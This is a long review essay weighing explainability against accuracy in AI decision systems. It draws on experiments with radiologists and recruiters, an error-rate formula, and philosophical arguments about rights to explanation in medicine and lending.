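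When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, radiologists still did significantly better with the step-by-step format. When they used only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored about 94% with the step-by-step argument and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. That comparison may be too strict, because it leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference. The experiment supports step-by-step explanations, but their true benefit over a plain diagnosis could be well below 7.2 points.

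In this experiment, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were more than twice as likely as the others to agree with a wrong first suggestion. This was surprising, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon. The lists were slightly longer on average than the step-by-step arguments, so more explanation was not better in itself.

These experiments used images, records or written cases, and none of them followed patients to see whether explanations improved their health.

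### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If people alone average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with AI average 66.4%, g is 0.64.

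Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. According to Guo and colleagues, about half of the studies included an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

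Two years later, in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). By October 2026 the agents had produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. Much as before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier study, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

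This does not yet prove that explanations have started to work. The experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways, such as by using a better AI or an easier task. The researchers tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also compared people using AI with people working alone. In decision tasks the AI was usually much better than the people, so an explanation that only persuaded people to agree with it more often would have produced the same result.

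### When explanations help

In the successful tests, people had something to learn, as with fake reviews, and the explanation gave it to them in a form they could use. The explanation's accuracy also matters. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another experiment, wrong explanations of architectural styles left people worse at the task even after the AI was removed.

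Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must also let its user check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they do. Highlighting a fracture on an X-ray lets a doctor look at the spot and see whether the bone is broken, whereas a list of the inputs that influenced a loan decision doesn't let anyone verify it. Guo and colleagues reply that information can be useful without revealing the right answer. A notice that the model is often wrong doesn't help a doctor check its answer in a particular case, but it may lead them to rely on what they know about the patient. This is a good counterexample to a strict rule, although a general warning is not an explanation in the sense that most of these experiments tested.

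### Why ratings are poor evidence of usefulness

People can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared such "placebic" explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain new information about how the system works. They asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the largest total payout. After each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the best answer. One group saw only this answer, another also got a placebic explanation, and a third got the answer with an actionable explanation. All three groups then did ten more problems without help.

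People given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given empty ones (p = 0.0025), and they earned larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people who saw the best answer without an explanation (p = 0.07), so the benefit over the answer alone is less certain. Empty explanations were no better than none. People rated the empty and informative explanations as equally satisfying, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown a developer which version worked.

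Other experiments support Shymanski and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting changed how people used the AI but barely changed their average trust in it. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the heatmaps matched their ability to predict what the AI would do only when the heatmaps were fully correct. The ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were faulty, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

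People's ratings of their own reliance on an AI partly match their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. But even a perfect measure of how much people follow advice would not show whether they follow the right advice. People who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less.

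The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from Nicolson and colleagues. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful had generally improved with them, and those who disagreed had generally got worse (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.74). Earlier research had found no such link. With only ten participants, the result could be due to chance, but it may also reflect the question, which asked whether the explanations had helped with the estimates, not whether people liked them. The clinicians answered after finishing the task, so a hospital could use such ratings to decide who should keep seeing explanations, but not to choose a system before anyone has tried it.

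## If outcomes are what matter, should accuracy come first?

Anyone who judges a system purely by its results has a simple reason to put accuracy first. A patient with a blocked artery, for example, needs somebody to find the blockage and may not care how. Most philosophers who defend this view write about medicine. Several of their critics agree that results are what count, but dispute whether the more accurate model still gives better results once a doctor or an official has to act on its output.

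### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, who defended the pneumonia model's prediction about asthma, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2019. London starts with structural engineering, a field in which explanations deserve trust. Engineers know enough about materials and loads to calculate how a bridge will behave before anyone builds it. They can give a causal explanation for each design choice, and that explanation is a good reason to believe the bridge will stand.

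Medicine rarely has such complete knowledge. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better.

But plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another false theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. Researchers also tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because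 those taking the supplements had higher rates of cancer and death.

London's last premise is that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials, so doctors adjust treatments using associations they have learned from experience. Perhaps nobody knows what information went into such a judgement, and an equally qualified colleague might judge differently. A program is at least easier to test than a doctor's judgement.

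London concludes that careful testing should take priority over explanation where causal knowledge is poor. A less accurate model leaves some diseases undiagnosed and sends some healthy people for needless tests. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show a benefit that makes up for these harms.

This conclusion is narrower than "accuracy comes first" because it covers only fields where the causes are poorly understood, and it still allows a simpler model that has demonstrated advantages. London also asks for much more than a good test-set score, such as a vendor's high AUC from one hospital. Developers should test each model on several datasets, find the conditions in which it fails, and compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure patients' health.

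The comparison with drugs has a weak point. Doctors did not know how aspirin worked, but they knew what was in the pill. With an opaque model, nobody knows which parts of the input determine its predictions. A model that reads X-rays, for example, may be relying on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a more general theory, which they call computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* In philosophy, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people trust a thermometer on these grounds without knowing how it works. Durán and Jongsma argue that medical staff can likewise justifiably believe that a program has calculated the right chemotherapy dose if the program is reliable.

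They list four signs that a program is reliable. Its developers should have checked its outputs against known solutions and experimental data. They should also have tested whether its results reflect the core of the model or come from a poor simplification. The program should have a track record, including its failures. Experts should have examined it and approved its use. This last condition excludes some programs that score well. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It might pass a technical test, but experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

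Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace such checks. If a second program produces a heat map to explain an opaque model's diagnosis, the doctor has to trust that program too, and it may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on a post-hoc explanation alone, but it does not apply to Rudin's proposal, because a rule list needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma's only reply to Rudin is that insisting on interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of using AI. That is plausible for images and free text, but much less so for tables of patient data, where a good additive model can come close to boosted trees in accuracy.

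Their theory is also vague about how reliable a model must be. Grote objects in *The Allure of Simplicity* that, because it sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness, even a model slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable. A model that was right 57% of the time could then qualify because its predecessor was right 55% of the time.

Durán and Jongsma themselves add that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors who believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe might still act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Someone would still have to weigh these risks even if the program were more accurate.

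### Does a trial of AI carry over to the next hospital?

Grote accepts that medical AI needs trials but doubts that trial results carry over to new settings as well for a model as for a drug. Doctors often assume that a drug's effect in a well-run trial will recur in similar patients elsewhere, although philosophers of science dispute how far even this assumption is justified. A model is more exposed to distribution shift, so its performance may change even in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting eye disease did better than specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because they were taken in poor lighting.

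This shows that a hospital should repeat the test with its own equipment, as London would probably agree, but not that a readable model would have coped better, since a dark photograph is a problem for any model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that supports readability more directly. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care relied partly on whether a priest had visited the patient. The visits were a strong predictor in the original data, but the predictions could go wrong wherever priests visit more or less often. Anyone who sees that variable in the model can anticipate the problem before a trial.

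Grote prefers a model that people understand and that behaves stably to one that performs superbly in some conditions and fails badly in others. He describes this as a value judgement, but it also assumes that interpretable models are more stable, which few studies have tested. His main example is a network that compares a lesion on a mammogram with typical lesions it has learned. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have done on the same task, so the example doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the network interpretable.

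### Should regulators require explanations in health care?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a conclusion close to London's, but by criticising explanations. They oppose a rule that would let companies sell a black-box medical device only if it provides explanations, though they don't object to interpretable models. Companies would in practice meet such a rule with post-hoc explanations, which Babic and colleagues expect to give doctors "ersatz understanding", a feeling of knowing how the device works when they don't. If something goes wrong, the explanations could even hinder an investigation, because a device may contain several opaque components and an investigator would have to piece together a partial account of each.

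The rule would also keep out models that are hard to approximate. Babic and colleagues think this would reduce accuracy little with a few patient records, but could reduce it a lot with scans or genetic sequences. They would rather the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required clinical trials of higher-risk devices. When they wrote in 2021, the FDA had cleared most AI devices on the market as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a trial. Doctors already rely on trials and FDA review when they prescribe drugs. Many know little about a drug's trial, but they know that the FDA approved the drug and that other experts have scrutinised it.

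Babic and colleagues put accuracy first for diagnosis but make an exception for rationing. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they think it should use an interpretable model from the outset, even a less accurate one. They accept the loss of accuracy for the sake of procedural fairness.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that they know to be false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons don't match how they reached their judgement. Hatherley et al. cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone. They also suggest combining such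 explanations with information about who built the system, what data they used, and where it is known to fail.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks post-hoc explanations are worthless. It answers Babic and colleagues less well, because a regulator who requires explanations for every device needs evidence that they help in general. Hatherley and colleagues say more research is needed on when explanations help.

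### When a better model does not give better decisions

The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard borrow London's phrase to argue against him that putting accuracy first can be a lethal prejudice too. A model helps patients only if doctors use it well. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, and people are especially likely to reject an algorithm's advice when it seems opaque, when they have seen it make a mistake, or when they are experts themselves. A less accurate model that doctors follow sensibly could save more lives. Such reluctance appears in a survey cited by Abgrall and colleagues, in which 71% of intensive-care professionals either doubted or were unsure that AI could be used reliably in their decisions. But reluctance may fade as doctors gain experience with a system, so it is a stronger reason for introducing the system carefully than for giving up accuracy permanently.

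Buijsman builds on this to argue that anyone who cares only about outcomes should usually want explanations. In high-stakes settings a person normally makes the final decision, which may be more or less accurate than the AI's advice. People may reject good advice or accept bad advice, and how often they follow it depends only slightly on how good it is. In one experiment, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. In another, management consultants using GPT-4 did 23% worse on a business problem than consultants working without it, and those given a short training session did worse still.

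One of Buijsman's examples is less convincing. He cites Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment as a case where an accurate AI failed to improve people's decisions. But the AI was right on only half of the reviews, so following it every time would not have helped.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua could check their choices because the applications described real people who had taken a standard numeracy test. Some recruiters worked alone. Others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were practice, and the remaining 32 counted.

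Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each application and followed the recommendations more often. Dell'Acqua attributes this to good advice making effort seem pointless, so that people stop catching the mistakes that remain. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the less accurate AI.

The difference in performance was small, however. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The difference between the two AIs was statistically significant only on another measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence in each choice. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described one AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing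 "well", so the wording may have caused some of the effect. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would recur in a new experiment, but thinks the difference in effort is more likely to.

Collins draws the opposite lesson from Buijsman. Working alone, the 85%-accurate AI would have beaten every group of recruiters that lacked perfect advice. For a simple prediction task like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters.

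The experiment supports Buijsman's claim that a more accurate AI need not lead to more accurate decisions. It doesn't show whether explanations would have helped, because no group received any. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions, but he argues that they don't produce real understanding, so experiments with them don't show what real understanding would do. He cites more direct evidence, including a study of reasoning puzzles in which people who got only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, while those who also saw explanations relied on it less. He concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, his argument gives no reason to reject it.

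Buijsman slightly overstates his disagreement with London when he describes London as treating the AI's accuracy as the only relevant consideration. The trials London asks for measure what happens to patients, so they would reveal a model that doctors ignore or follow blindly. The disagreement matters in practice when nobody has run such a trial and a hospital has to guess from the model's accuracy how its staff will perform with it.

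### Counting the final errors

A simple formula shows what the hospital would need to know. Let e be the share of cases in which the model is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share w of the model's correct outputs. Then

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

The first term is the model's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the new errors the reviewer adds. A reviewer who trusts the model blindly has a low c, and one who stubbornly distrusts it has a high w.

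In this invented example, an opaque model is wrong in 8% of cases and an interpretable one in 10%. Reviewers overturn 2% of correct outputs from either model. They correct only 10% of the opaque model's errors because they can't see how it reached its answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Model and reviewer | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Final errors |
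|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, no reviewer | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Opaque, c = 10% | 80 | 8 | 18 | 90 |
| Interpretable, c = 10% | 100 | 10 | 18 | 108 |
| Interpretable, c = 28% | 100 | 28 | 18 | 90 |
| Interpretable, c = 40% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |

With the opaque model, the final error is 9.0%. The interpretable model does better only if its reviewers correct more than about 28% of its errors, nearly three times the share they correct with the opaque one. In this example, the opaque model's reviewers add more errors than they correct, so the error would fall to 8% if the hospital could let that model decide alone. The interpretable model's reviewers would then have to correct more than 38% of its errors for it to do better.

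The required improvement depends heavily on the gap in accuracy. If the interpretable model were wrong in 8.4% of cases instead of 10%, reviewers would need to correct only about 14% of its errors. That would make the gap 0.4 points, the same as Pollack and colleagues found for the four-fifths of kidneys on which their two rule models agreed. But readability could also make reviewers overconfident. If the interpretable model were wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overturned 3% of its correct outputs instead of 2%, they would have to correct about 37% of its errors to end up with fewer errors than with the more accurate model.

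On Collins's figures, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI had a final error rate of 25.6%. The formula then implies that they overturned about one in eight of the AI's correct recommendations if they corrected none of its mistakes, and more if they corrected some. So they also lost accuracy by rejecting good advice, although Dell'Acqua's phrase "falling asleep" suggests only that they accepted too much bad advice.

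A hospital choosing between the two models would have to measure e for each model on its own patients, and c and w for its own staff using each model. Published studies rarely report these numbers. Schemmer and colleagues report how often people followed and rejected advice, but only for cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, whereas c and w cover all cases. The evidence that explanations raise c is also mixed. In one experiment already described, people overruled wrong advice slightly less often when it came with an explanation.

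Such a study would need about 8,000 cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a final error of 9.0% and one of 7.8%. Researchers should also count missed diseases and false alarms separately, because one may be far worse than the other. If a reviewer can choose among many diagnoses, c should include only the errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer.

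### Errors outside the model

The value of e that matters is the error rate in daily use, which bad data can raise. In Rudin's COMPAS example, a 1% rate of typing errors puts a mistake in about 73% of forms. Suppose the opaque model has 130 inputs and one faulty form in 20 gives the wrong yes-or-no output because of the mistake. Mistakes then reverse nearly 4% of the model's outputs, and its error rate rises from 8% to about 11%. Under the same assumptions, the interpretable model, with three inputs, still has an error rate close to 10%, so it becomes the more accurate model.

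But a mistake probably matters more on a short form. If half of the faulty three-item forms gave a reversed output, the interpretable model's error rate would also be about 11%. The number of inputs is also separate from opacity. A readable regression can have 300 inputs and a neural network can have five, and software can often copy the data from existing records without any typing. Rudin's point therefore supports short forms, and it supports interpretable models only to the extent that they need fewer inputs.

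Another of Rudin's points bears directly on c and w. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes seriousness will leave it out, and one who knows that it doesn't still can't tell how much to adjust the score. With a three-line rule, anyone can see what is missing. Judges could also learn this from a clear label on an opaque model, but not how much weight to give the missing fact.

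Explanations may also reduce errors over time. Buijsman argues that people who know the reasoning behind a decision can show where it went wrong, which helps the organisation fix the system. He admits that developers can sometimes find the cause without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, the cause was obvious from the mistake. He also admits that finding a fault in a neural network doesn't mean anyone can repair it without creating others.

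### Giving the reviewer a different job

Buijsman's solution is to stop asking people to check an opaque model's outputs. He describes a sepsis system that suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand, and they can explain it without mentioning the AI.

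In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. A case went forward if either raised a concern. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and found more cancers. A health insurer used a different arrangement, in which the AI approved straightforward claims and passed the rest to employees, who assessed them without its help. Every refusal therefore came from a person who could give reasons.

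These arrangements let an organisation use the most accurate model without making anyone defend an output they can't explain, but they suit some tasks better than others. The insurer could automate approvals because a customer rarely contests being paid, and a mistaken payment costs only money. A parole board couldn't safely automate either decision, because a wrong release can be as serious as a wrong refusal. It would still have to choose between the two models, or have people decide every case without the AI's verdict.

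## Are people owed an explanation even at a cost in accuracy?

Suppose a trial showed that an opaque model leads to better lending decisions than any readable one, even counting the mistakes that bank staff add. Anyone who cares only about outcomes would use the opaque model. Several philosophers argue that the bank would still owe an explanation to the people it refuses, or to the public, whether or not explanations make decisions more accurate.

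In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a $20,000 loan to train as a nurse, and the bank refuses her using an opaque model. Her file still lists an $8,000 debt that she has repaid. She may want to correct the error, improve her next application, or contest the refusal because she suspects the bank of judging her by her postcode, and she would need different information for each.

| Her aim | What she needs to know | What would tell her |
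|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Which facts the bank used, and whether the wrong one mattered | Her file, and a rerun of the model without the old debt |
| Improve her next application | Which changes within her reach would lead to approval | Several counterfactuals, or general rules about what changes the result |
| Contest the refusal | Which rule the bank applied, and why it considers the rule fair | The rule and the reasons for it |

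A list of attribution scores wouldn't fully serve any of these aims. If debt had a large negative score, she might check that entry in her file, but she wouldn't learn from the score how much less debt would be enough or why debt should count so heavily.

### Self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanation because they need it for "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The right applies only to institutions that have power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them. It must also be worth the burdens it places on everyone affected, including the decision-makers.

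Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which the applicant could use to contest the refusal. A causal explanation describes what people generally have to do to get the result they want, which would help her improve her next application. Neither requires a detailed account of how the model processed her case. A general account of the rules is usually enough, provided people can get free expert help, much as welfare claimants do from a caseworker.

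Vredenburgh's best evidence that general rules can be enough is Robodebt, an Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to earn $1,000 every fortnight, even while rightly claiming benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing how the system handled their own case. But the loan applicant would also need to see her file, because no general rule would reveal the old debt.

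The weak point in Vredenburgh's argument is the suggestion that an institution could keep a complex model and explain it with simpler rules fitted to its outputs. Such rules are a surrogate model and can misdescribe the original, and Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. If the rules use debt but the model uses postcode, an applicant could pay off everything she owes and be refused again.

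Vredenburgh sets a stricter standard for models that simple rules cannot describe well. When the stakes are high, an institution that distributes harms or entitlements may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. Rough descriptions are more acceptable for benefits such as jobs, because one employer's refusal usually matters less. Vredenburgh notes that US law treats credit more like an entitlement, since lenders must give the main reasons for every refusal. Applicants also need more personalized explanations where credit matters more to their prospects, and less personalized ones where banks use many different scoring models.

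### Planning one's life

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, tries to isolate the harm done by opacity alone. He imagines GOV-1, a system that chooses government employees better than any person or other program could. It is fair, people trust it, and rejected candidates can have their applications reconsidered, but nobody knows how it weighs candidates' answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for high grades or join an exchange programme, and may have left the student union to take an extra maths course that the system gives no weight. Vaassen concludes that even a perfect system can undermine people's autonomy if they can't tell how to affect its decisions.

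The people affected are owed the explanation, and they need it before they apply as well as afterwards. A general account would be enough if it describes robust patterns, meaning changes that would affect the outcome in most circumstances. A developer can look for these by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the model's internals. Vaassen admits that it is an open question whether this works reliably for complex models. He also wants people to have several options, because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest to make. The loan applicant might find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode.

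Vaassen and Vredenburgh differ on what a causal explanation should cover. Vredenburgh wants it to cover the bank's rules and what makes people more likely to repay, partly to discourage gaming the system. Vaassen wants it to cover what changes the model's output. If the model relies on something that merely correlates with repayment, a loan applicant needs Vaassen's version, because becoming a safer borrower might not get her the loan.

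Vaassen doesn't think autonomy justifies transparency regardless of the consequences. If the government revealed that GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, rich families would benefit most. If it revealed that GOV-1 rewards membership of a debating club, students might join only for the credit, and membership would predict less about their skills. Requiring reasons that lay people can follow could also exclude good reasons that only experts can understand.

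### Power and the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that good results are not enough to justify governing people. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise their power, and a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet both conditions. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick something up, the passer-by cannot tell whether the order carries any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the 100 residents authority.

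On this view, the bank owes an explanation mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the applicant. It needn't explain every refusal, but it must be able to if asked. The public should be able to learn what rules the system applies, what data its developers used, whether it treats similar people alike, and who is responsible for it. If publishing these details would help people cheat, the bank could disclose them to the public's representatives instead. These disclosures might expose a lender that uses people's browsing history, but they wouldn't tell the applicant about her old debt.

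Lazar says the public doesn't need a technical account of how the model works. But he does want to know whether its decisions rest on the right reasons, and whether a tiny change in the data or an equally accurate model would have reversed the result. A bank can check for reversals by rerunning its models. Finding the reasons behind a decision is much harder because it requires a faithful explanation, so Lazar's demands go beyond a general account of the rules.

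It is also debatable whether a bank governs anyone. Lazar counts decisions about creditworthiness as an exercise of power, but a small lender has little power over people who can easily borrow elsewhere. The argument is stronger for a scoring company whose model most banks use.

Lazar, replying to those who put accuracy first, grants that patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. But medicine has trials to check what works, and doctors and patients generally want the same thing. Neither is true of many other uses of AI. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts rearrest, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have been arrested again if released. Similarly, a bank learns whether the people it approves repay, but not whether those it refuses would have. It could find out by lending to a random sample of people its model would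 refuse, at some cost. Until it does, it cannot fully test the claim that its opaque model is more accurate.

### Doctors and patients

Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment to the patient. A patient choosing between a longer life and less suffering needs to know why the doctor recommends a particular treatment for them, so a general account of the rules isn't enough.

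Chan allows two exceptions. Doctors may use an opaque system the way people use a spellchecker, accepting a suggestion only after confirming it independently. They may also use one, with consent, for patients whose condition is so desperate that they have little to lose. In reply to London's point about lithium, Chan says that doctors know which facts about the patient and the clinical trials led them to prescribe it, whereas with an opaque model they wouldn't know which facts about the patient mattered.

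Some of Chan's reasons are about outcomes. He argues, for example, that patients who understand a treatment are more likely to continue with it despite side effects. A trial that measured patients' health would already count that benefit, so only dignity and autonomy could justify accepting worse results. But autonomy can also favour the opaque system. Chan suggests that when a doctor and an AI system disagree, the doctor might explain that the system is opaque and let the patient decide. Other patients should arguably have the same choice.

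The argument applies only partly to the loan, because a bank and an applicant don't make the decision together. A debt adviser helping the applicant choose between borrowing less now and waiting a year is closer to Chan's doctor. An adviser who merely passed on a program's recommendation couldn't tell her which of her circumstances had mattered.

### Does the duty attach to decisions or to systems?

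Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the principle that AI must be explainable. People don't have to explain every decision they make, only those that call for an explanation, and Robbins would treat AI the same way. A general requirement would needlessly restrict low-risk uses. But refusing a loan does call for an explanation, so he thinks banks shouldn't use opaque machine learning to make that decision.

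Robbins argues that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. The applicant can object to the use of her postcode only if she knows that postcodes shouldn't count. But if the bank has a list of acceptable considerations, he argues, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

Robbins is right that the duty to explain depends on the decision, and Vredenburgh and Lazar also make it depend on the stakes. Robbins is less convincing in arguing that machine learning is unnecessary once we know which reasons are acceptable. A bank may know that income, debt and missed payments are acceptable reasons without knowing how much each should count. An additive model can learn that from data while using only those inputs. People can also recognise a bad reason when they see one, even if they couldn't have listed them all beforehand.

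### Can outcomes alone reveal discrimination?

Krishnan argued in 2020 that finding discrimination doesn't require an explainable model. In Buijsman's summary of the argument, the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and developers have ways to correct it without making the model explainable. Suppose the bank approves 75% of men and 56% of women with similar incomes and debts. An auditor can see the gap without knowing anything about the model, whereas the explanation given to one woman might look reasonable.

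Vredenburgh partly agrees. Discrimination is hard to detect in a single case, so US employment law relies on statistical patterns, which the employer must then justify. But the pattern doesn't show whether the employer has a good justification, and people often can't use such evidence without help. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who was rejected for several low-skilled jobs. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a parent with legal training.

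Krishnan's argument is therefore strong for auditors looking for unequal treatment of groups, but much weaker for the loan applicant, who could be wrongly refused because of an old debt even if the bank approved men and women at the same rate.

### Is this a double standard?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand transparency hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers. A hiring committee might explain a rejection by saying that the candidate's references were unconvincing, and nobody asks it to describe what happened in its members' brains. A related objection, similar to Lipton's, is that the reasons people give are often rationalisations.

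Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking, by saying what evidence it used, which procedure it followed and who had the authority to decide. Vaassen applies the same standard to people and machines. If a committee unconsciously marks down candidates with foreign-sounding names, the reasons it sincerely gives leave out a pattern that candidates need to know about. Buijsman adds that even imperfect reasons give other people something to evaluate.

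These replies answer the charge of a double standard, but anyone who accepts them must also demand more from people. A bank that replaced its model with loan officers would have to check whether the officers' stated reasons matched their decisions.

The objection also raises again the question of whether a justification is enough. Lazar thinks it isn't, because a justification shows only that the result was acceptable, not how the bank reached it or whether the bank had the authority to decide. For the applicant, it depends on what she wants the justification for. One that cites her debts gives her something to contest, but it would mislead her about how to prepare her next application if the real cause was her postcode.

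### Keeping the opaque model out of the refusal

Buijsman, whose case for explanations rests partly on outcomes, proposes meeting these demands without making the model explainable. The person responsible should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque model. This rules out most designs in which the model's output is essentially the decision.

An excluded design would show a loan officer the model's recommendation to refuse and ask the officer to sign it. The officer might add a paragraph about debt, but could not say why the model had recommended refusal. A permitted design would follow the health insurer described earlier. The model would approve clear cases and send the rest to officers, who would decide by the bank's published criteria without seeing its score. If they refused an applicant, they could give her their own reasons, such as an unpaid debt, and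 she could show them that she had repaid it.

This is a good compromise, but it has drawbacks. Officers may judge the remaining cases less accurately than the model would. Knowing that the model didn't approve these applicants could also make officers more inclined to refuse them. The insurer reduced this problem by describing such claims as complicated cases that needed human attention. Nobody can explain why the model sent a particular person for review, so the bank would still need Krishnan's kind of audit to check whether it sends women more often than men. Unlike a mistaken insurance payment, a mistaken loan can harm the recipient by leaving them with a debt they cannot repay.

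### How much accuracy would each view give up?

These views support different senses of "prioritise". The last column applies each view to the loan, which extends Chan's argument beyond medicine.

| View | Sense of "prioritise" | May the opaque model refuse the applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | A minimum level, which rises with the stakes | Only if she can learn how to meet its rules |
| Lazar | A minimum for the whole system, which an extremely valuable goal can override | Yes, if the public can check that the system is legitimate |
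| Vaassen | A weight to balance against other goods | Yes, if the benefits outweigh the loss of autonomy |
| Chan | A strict requirement with two exceptions | Only if staff can confirm the refusal independently |
| Robbins | A strict requirement for some decisions and none for others | No |
| Buijsman | A strong requirement for the decision, but not for the model | No, though it may approve her |

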